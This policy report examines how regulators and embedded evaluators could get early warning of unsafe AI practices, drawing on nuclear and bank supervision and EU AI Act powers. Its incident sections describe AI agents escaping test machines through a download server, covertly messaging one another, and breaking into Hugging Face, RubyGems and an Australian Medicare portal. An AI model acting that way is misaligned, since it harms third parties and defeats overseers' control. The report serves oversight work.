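
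Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Workers may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. They can report safety concerns directly to an inspector, and their employer may not punish them for it.

Inspectors can normally stay at one site for up to seven years, and the NRC restricts its employees from owning shares in the companies it regulates. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the agency's costs, but they can't choose their inspectors or cut their inspectors' pay. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but a resident inspector can't.

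### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's cooling water contains boric acid, which had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

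The NRC's inspectors had seen several symptoms. Rust particles kept clogging the radiation monitors' filters, so staff sometimes had to change the filters every day or two instead of once a month. Boric acid kept building up on the plant's air coolers. During a refueling shutdown in April 2000, a resident inspector saw a plant report that described rust-colored deposits on the reactor lid.

Congress's Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the inspectors had not recognized the importance of these signs or fully passed on what they knew. Each sign had a plausible innocent explanation. The plant had other small leaks, and both the industry and the NRC thought that acid on a hot lid would dry into fairly harmless crystals. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse well run, and its regional managers were focusing more on plants with worse records.

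The agency had another chance after inspectors found dangerous nozzle cracks at a different plant in 2001. It asked operators of similar reactors to check their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency accepted a compromise date of February 16. Its inspector general later found that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced that decision. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about its earlier inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

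The inspectors had the access they needed, so more access would probably not have helped. They lacked specialist knowledge of this kind of corrosion, and nobody had the job of putting the clues together. An evaluator at an AI company could similarly miss the pattern in a few unexplained outbound connections, because an engineer can plausibly attribute each one to a software update. Keeping a shared list of unexplained events and having a specialist review it every month would reduce this risk with little extra work.

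One failure doesn't show that resident inspectors usually fail. When inspectors get a faulty valve repaired early, no accident happens and nobody hears about the repair, so their successes are hard to count.

### Examiners assigned to large banks

American regulators also assign staff full time to the largest banks. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps some examiners in permanent offices at the banks. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, since they can read a bank's records and question its staff remotely. AI companies also keep most of their records on computers, so steady access probably matters more than working on site.

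OCC examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Regulators generally move the lead examiner to another bank within five years. Senior examiners who leave the government must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

Even a large team can miss a serious problem. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not followed up on warning signs in the reports it did receive. Banks are so large that examiners depend heavily on summaries the banks prepare.

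### Anthropic's commitment

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing bank supervision as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models (the full pledge is quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the pledge.

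The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work itself and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess.

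On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work under much broader terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

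Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, and were still seeking it as late as October 5, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express.

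Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

METR's review of another part of that August report shows what outsiders can learn from internal documents. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference is tiny, but it would matter to a regulator whose rule applied at a factor of two. METR published its review on November 5, about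 three months after the report.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on November 16, and the published terms give them much less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms for all four.

| Evaluator | Subject | Time | Important limits |
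|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Secret misbehavior by models | Six people for four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | The largest reinforcement learning run | No published end date | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results about internal-only models; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
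| Goodfire | Models during training | No published end date | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It isn't taking payment, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The two organizations plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

Embedded evaluators often learn most from unplanned conversations, and OpenAI has restricted these. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that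 evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its sensitive-information rules. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an engineer who has doubts about a test machine now has a reason not to share them with Apollo. An engineer at a nuclear plant could take such doubts straight to the resident inspector, with legal protection.

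As thezvi points out, none of the four pilots is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo might come across a badly isolated machine in the records of suspicious behavior it receives, but nobody is assigned to look for one. METR's work at Anthropic covers company practices, so its team has a better chance of finding such a machine.

Evaluators working inside a company can still produce useful findings, even on a narrow subject. In a separate project before the pilots, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, which METR reported on October 22.

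### Who hears about the findings

As of December 2026, the published terms don't require any of these evaluators to report to a regulator. METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic, so officials will generally see them at the same time as the public. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will get a version in which OpenAI can request redactions.

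A delay in publishing findings can cancel much of the time saved by embedding evaluators. If an evaluator finds an open path on March 10 and publishes a report in June, the company can close the path in March, but a regulator that relies on the report can't warn other developers until June. A report that covered only released models might never mention the path.

The AI Office could formally ask OpenAI for the unredacted Transluce report, since officials already know it will exist. An embedded evaluator who alerted the authorities directly would not be covered by California's law, which protects certain employees who disclose dangers, because embedded evaluators are not employees of the company. The state's November proposal to protect contractors might help some evaluators, but perhaps not unpaid ones.

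### The Hungarian proposal

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would work for the public. They would join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks and intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping work on a dangerous model, according to 444.hu's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the members would have security clearance and that a network of national contact points would handle cases in which a company lost control of a model.

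Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued on December 1 that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over such efforts. His proposal would give the first warning directly to people with the power to act. But it is still a discussion paper, and the EU would probably need new legislation to station officials at companies that do most of their development in the United States. The American government could also object, as it did to foreign access to Mythos.

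The EU would also need many more specialists. Giving each of six developers a team of 15 to 20, like those the Federal Reserve assigned to large banks, would take 90 to 120 people. The AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began in August, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. They could fill about two such teams if they did nothing else.

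### Objections and replies

People who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. A 2009 review by finance professor David Beim, commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that its examiners were often too deferential to banks. AI evaluators may start out even closer to the industry. SE Gyges notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. Goodfire is also in an awkward position, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

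Rotating inspectors limits these ties, but those who move on take their knowledge of the company with them. Davis-Besse also shows the value of continuity, because it is hard for a newcomer to connect clues that appear over several years. Changing half the team each year would keep some of that knowledge while bringing in people who might question what the others had stopped noticing.

SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Rotation does not prevent this. A law could give evaluators a right to stay and have a public body choose them and pay them from fees on developers, much as the NRC does with its inspectors. Without such a law, an evaluator who finds something serious has to consider whether publishing it will end their access.

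Security is a more reasonable concern when evaluators work at several companies. Reuters reported that the companies discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and banning people from working at two developers at once. The ban would protect secrets with modest drawbacks, but an engineer is unlikely to speak frankly about a manager's mistake in front of a company observer. Anthropic has separated the embedded METR team from colleagues who work with the company on other projects. It also withholds its models' design, which would tell an evaluator little about how well the company isolates its test machines.

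The cost is small for the largest developers. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, a team of 20 would cost $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heaviest duties begin. Finding 20 qualified people for each company would be much harder than paying them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he would rather have six than none. He says they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the lab's documents.

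AI can help inspectors with the reading, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed the limits of this approach. The three investigators spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A small team would probably do better to check a few of the most important practices in person, such as network isolation and alert handling.

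A legal duty for evaluators to tell a regulator about serious findings within a few days would fix the largest gap in the current arrangements. Companies might respond by showing evaluators less, which is a serious problem while access is voluntary, so the duty would have to come with a legal right of access. Inspections of nuclear plants already combine the two. Staff might also become more guarded, but nuclear plant workers still bring safety concerns to resident inspectors even though they know the inspectors report to the NRC.

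## What a regulator can do once it is warned

After officials are warned about an open network path, someone at the company still has to close it. If the company stalls, officials need a legal way to make it act. The European Commission has the widest powers to compel a company. American authorities can demand information, but they generally have to win or settle a case to change how a developer tests its models.

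### From conversation to fine

Shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, a Commission official said the office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If talking fails, the Commission can take four further steps.

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What it can obtain or impose |
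|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | A company willing to talk | Whatever the company chooses to share |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A legal basis, a purpose, a list of what it wants and a deadline | Documents and answers that help it check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient answers under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate; consultation of the AI Board | Access to the model |
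| Corrective measures (Article 93) | A need for them; to require risk reduction, an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern | Steps to comply, steps to reduce a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, and preliminary findings that the company has had a chance to answer | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

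The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so for the largest developers the 3% limit applies.

According to Mondaq, a request for information in an investigation of a finished AI system can be simple or made by decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is wrong or misleading. It must answer a request made by decision. The rules for models are less clear. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company for not answering that. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine any failure to comply with a request under Article 91, with no exception for simple ones, so a company that ignored the first request would be taking a legal risk.

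Article 93 is awkward to use against unsafe practices. Under the 2024 text, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model, and a model may behave the same way whether or not the machine it runs on can reach the internet. If a company admitted in writing that its test machines could reach the internet, officials might still have to evaluate the model before they could require the company to disconnect the machines. In the meantime, they could threaten a fine for breaching the Act's general duties on risk and cybersecurity.

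A negotiated fix would probably be quicker. A company can offer commitments while it is discussing corrective measures with officials, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. If the company breaks one, the Commission can reopen the closed case under the implementing regulation for these powers, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

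Under the regulation, the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a provisional finding of a breach. A fine takes longer because the company must have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the conduct ends if it was continuing. It can therefore still fine a company for an unsafe practice that officials discovered a year late.

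Even the lightest formal step may be too slow to prevent the harm. Suppose officials hear about the open path on March 15. If they take a week to draft a request and give the company three weeks to answer, the reply arrives on April 12, eleven days after the agent escaped. The formal powers matter here mostly because they give the company a reason to act on an informal call.

### The requests of August 2026

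In an interview Euractiv published on August 26, 2026, Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mätzler dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. August 24 is almost certainly right, since the interview came out before August 29.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. On October 9, she told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reports. That question could expose badly isolated test machines, and officials asked it about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

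The Commission has not said how many companies received the safety questions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, but Euractiv and Mondaq both give that number for the separate requests about copyright and training data. Mätzler adds that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

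Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these may not have been among the first. In August, Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and it had certainly been talking to both companies.

Arab48 points out that a request does not establish a breach. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. By December 2, 100 days after the first letters, it had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine over the incidents. That is not slow for a legal investigation, but the typical interval between major model releases is only slightly longer.

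### Models that nobody has released

The Commission may also lack authority over the models it is asking about. Article 2 exempts research and testing before release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers therefore say the Act does not cover models that are still being tested.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing but said they start to apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

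This reading makes sense as policy, since the exemption presumably exists because a contained experiment endangers nobody outside, but the Act's text gives it less support. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission could cite the exemption's exclusion of "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well.

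Even if the courts accepted the official's reading, it would do little to help officials act on an early warning. The Act would not apply to an unreleased model until it escaped, so officials could punish the break-in but could not compel the company to fix the open path a month earlier.

A broader reading of the rules would let regulators act sooner. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. Article 55 supports this reading, because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as its use. Companies must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk criteria, which can happen before training ends. However, a developer could argue that these duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and that it therefore owes them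 only for models it releases there.

It is a stretch to call it testing when hundreds of engineers use an unreleased model every day to write code for a company's products. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, says the model rules should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the rules may cover more important internal uses. The same recital says the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. But recitals do not bind the courts the way articles do, and a model that staff use only in San Francisco has arguably never reached the EU market.

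The Commission's case is strongest when a released model took part, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face attack, because the exemption covers only activity before release. If a company tests released and unreleased models on the same machines, officials could ask how it contains the released ones and also learn whether the unreleased ones can get out. A company that refused to answer would probably end up in the EU courts, where a case can take years.

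### What American authorities can compel

California's Attorney General can demand far more information than the office that receives incident reports can. General state law lets him subpoena records and question witnesses, and a company that refuses may have to justify its refusal to a judge. He can then sue a large developer for penalties under SB 53. To make a company change its test environments, he would probably have to negotiate a settlement or seek an injunction under the state's broader ban on unlawful business practices. The shutdown power that state officials proposed in November would be faster, but it would apply only to imminent catastrophes.

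The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from a company it suspects of breaking the law. It can also order companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine itself, which the company can appeal.

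No federal law that the FTC enforces requires developers to isolate their test machines. The agency would have to show that a company had acted unfairly or deceived consumers, for example by advertising its test environments as secure when its engineers knew they were not isolated. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Its orders in data security cases have often lasted 20 years and required an outside assessment every two years. A similar order against an AI developer would create a regular audit that Congress has never required, although two years is a long time between checks of a network setting.

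### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators can fail to get a problem fixed even when they have early information, strong legal powers and a cooperative company. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, collapsed on March 10, 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

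The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank shows that its staff knew about problems at the bank before it failed. In November 2021, they issued six findings about how the bank managed its cash and planned for a loss of deposits. In May 2022, they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. That August, they rated its governance deficient, which restricted its growth.

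Examiners were slower to act on the danger from rising interest rates. They noted weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the related rating, but the bank failed before they did. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks.

Supervisors had 16 months between the findings on deposits and the collapse. They spent more than seven of those months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which they never completed.

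The review gives several reasons. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how serious the weaknesses were. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and its move to the Federal Reserve's program for larger banks brought a new supervisory team and a long transition to tougher standards. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. No written policy required this, but they had come to believe their superiors expected it, and they kept collecting evidence while the problems grew.

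Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed part of this on policies from before his time as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision. His predecessor, Randal Quarles, disputed that explanation. The finding that supervisors acted too slowly is better supported, because the Government Accountability Office reached a similar conclusion in a separate report that month.

AI regulators could easily repeat this pattern. An official who learns that a developer's test machines are poorly isolated may ask for a plan, find it incomplete and ask for another. Each step is reasonable, but the machines remain poorly isolated throughout. A 16-month delay would also matter more in AI than in most industries, because at the rate Anthropic has reported, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 16-fold in that time.

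One remedy is to set a deadline for the regulator as well as the company. For example, a serious finding that remained open after 30 days could lead automatically to a formal decision, unless a senior official gave written reasons for waiting. But officials might rush weak cases or hesitate to record findings, so the rule should cover only a few clear problems, such as an agent with unauthorized internet access.

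Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a risky model, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The deadline applies only to the decision, and the office may decide to do nothing. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and a statement of the relevant facts, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. If a third of its members authorize it, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company.

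### Staff and willingness to act

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, and the office was adding 38 people in August. Even if the two groups do not overlap, they total 74, fewer than the 100 that the leaders of the code's safety chapter wanted for the safety unit alone.

Suppose a serious case needs six people: two engineers to test the model, two people to go through the company's records, a lawyer and a case manager. The 38 new staff could run six cases at once if they did nothing else. That would probably be enough for the handful of frontier developers, but the office also has to review more than 30 companies' answers about copyright and enforce rules on some finished AI products. A lawsuit over unreleased models could occupy its lawyers for years.

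Outside experts can help officials judge whether a company's answer is plausible. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and the scientific panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But these experts can't replace full-time staff who check every week whether a company has done what it promised.

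The American states have fewer resources. New York's office has barely begun to hire, and California's Office of Emergency Services handles AI alongside fires and earthquakes. The California Attorney General has experienced investigators and litigators, but they would need technical help to tell a dangerous network setting from a harmless one.

Federal Reserve examiners found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, but they were not confident that their superiors would support firm action on incomplete evidence. More staff would therefore not have been enough, although the Federal Reserve was short of resources. Its supervisory workforce shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

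European officials face similar pressure from outside. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Campaigners are pressing for stronger enforcement. Chloé Touzet of the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, has also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

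A large fine would be a poor first step for the office because it would take a long time, provoke the White House and depend on the unsettled question of how the law applies to unreleased models. A binding commitment to isolate test machines and check them every week would cost a developer little, so the company would have less reason to fight it. It would also give officials something definite to enforce the next time an agent got out.

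## Who noticed first in the incidents of 2026

The European Commission sent its first formal questions in late August 2026, more than a month after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its servers. Officials did not discover that attack or, as far as the public record shows, any of the others in the table below. Victims noticed two of the incidents as they happened. Developers found another two in old records, which they searched only after the Hugging Face attack became news.

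| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When a government heard | When the public learned | Days until developer / government / public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | From May 11, possibly May 5 | RubyGems and a security firm | Unknown; confirmed September 11 | Unknown | Attack: May 12. OpenAI's role: September 11 | Unknown, at most 123 / unknown / 1 for the attack, 123 for OpenAI's role |
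| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19, Australian time | OpenAI, in old records | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | 54 / 83 / 97 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 20 or 21 | Attack: July 16. OpenAI's role: July 21 | 9 / 9 or 10 / 5 for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, in old records | July 24 | Between July 24 and 30 | July 30 | 85–114 / 85–120 / 91–120 |
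| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google confirmed it in September | Unknown / unknown / 93–152 |

The last column measures the lag from the day the agents first got in, with a range where only the month is known. The unsafe practice behind a break-in usually started earlier, so its lag is longer.

The dates when government officials learned of the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic incidents are inferences. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20 and announced this on July 21, so officials could have known at most about a day before the public. Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24 and published them on July 30, so officials could have known about those at most six days early.

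### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On May 11, the security firm Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages in the library. Within a day, thousands of accounts had uploaded tens of thousands of them, according to Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users. A member of the RubyGems security team announced the attack on May 12. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* dates the first uploads to May 5 and puts the total much lower, at just over 2,000 packages.

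The agents were mostly collecting British local government documents that anyone could have downloaded. They also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that the RubyGems team did not yet know about. The team has found no evidence that this worked.

For four months, nobody publicly named the attacker. On September 11, researchers from Nightingale, the safety research group that Sydney Von Arx founded, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed this, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. The agents' methods also resembled those of OpenAI agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it to swap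 messages. OpenAI had kept the wiki incident secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

It is unclear when OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked RubyGems. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the software developer Willison (2026) gives two possible explanations if the company did not tell RubyGems about the attack. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose to stay silent. The first would be worse for regulators, because even with a reporting duty, a company cannot report an attack that it cannot find.

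None of the routes to regulators gave the first warning. An auditor with access to OpenAI's connection logs could probably have traced the attack in May, since thousands of uploads leave many records. A quarterly risk summary would not have included the attack unless OpenAI had already made the connection.

An informal call might have been the easiest way to find out. The "oai" labels were visible in May, and an official who followed software security news could have asked the few frontier developers whether the packages were theirs. That would have given at least one company a reason to check its logs a month before its agent entered the Medicare portal.

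### The Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

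Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had found it while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, the company emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Services Australia staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They told the country's signals intelligence agency on September 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

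The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to send the email, and the Australian government took the last nine to inform the prime minister's office. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from August 12, would have brought the email forward by 26 days but would not have shortened the 54 days before August 12.

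According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had planned to finish investigating before it told the agencies what had happened, and it now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. A phone call in mid-August would have avoided this delay. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and reportedly said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it, so a meeting between leaders is a poor substitute for contact between security teams.

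The first warning to a government was a voluntary email about an intrusion that had ended long before. The underlying practice was that OpenAI let agents with reduced safeguards work on the open internet and did not promptly review what they had done. An auditor could have exposed this without finding the Medicare breach, by asking when someone last reviewed a sample of those runs. A company document could also have exposed it, if it were required to state how soon after each run the review takes place.

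### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The report describes no response | 46 |
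| June 27 | An alert about agents probing the internal research network | Traced it to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop the test | 14 |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared software server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found | 6 |

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents regained internet access the next day. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and login details that its users had accidentally exposed. They took passwords, keys, some internal data and four private code repositories.

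Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over parts of its internal network, and they began shutting down the tests. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already canceled them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered its own agents were the attacker.

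Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. Staff had noticed and recorded the problem, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents, who could have stopped the tests, did not realize how significant the agents' messages were.

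Hugging Face's security staff gave the first warning, and they could do so only after the agents had broken in. A regulator could have learned of the danger sooner if developers had been required to report near misses. With a 72-hour deadline, a report on the events of May 26 would have been due by May 29, 43 days before the break-in. But the team that saw the agents on the internet would have had to recognize this as a near miss, and the decision of June 27 suggests that OpenAI's staff had come to regard such behavior as a nuisance during tests.

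An annual audit would probably not have found the practice before the attack. If such audits have a 50% chance of finding a practice that is under way, the chance that one would have found this practice in the 46 days before the attack is about 6% (0.5 × 46/365). Even then, the simplest check, trying to open an outside web page from a test machine, might have failed. The page would probably have been blocked, because OpenAI had set up the machines to block direct connections to the internet. The agents got around this through flaws in a server they were allowed to use for downloading software, and the evidence was in that server's logs and in the agents' messages.

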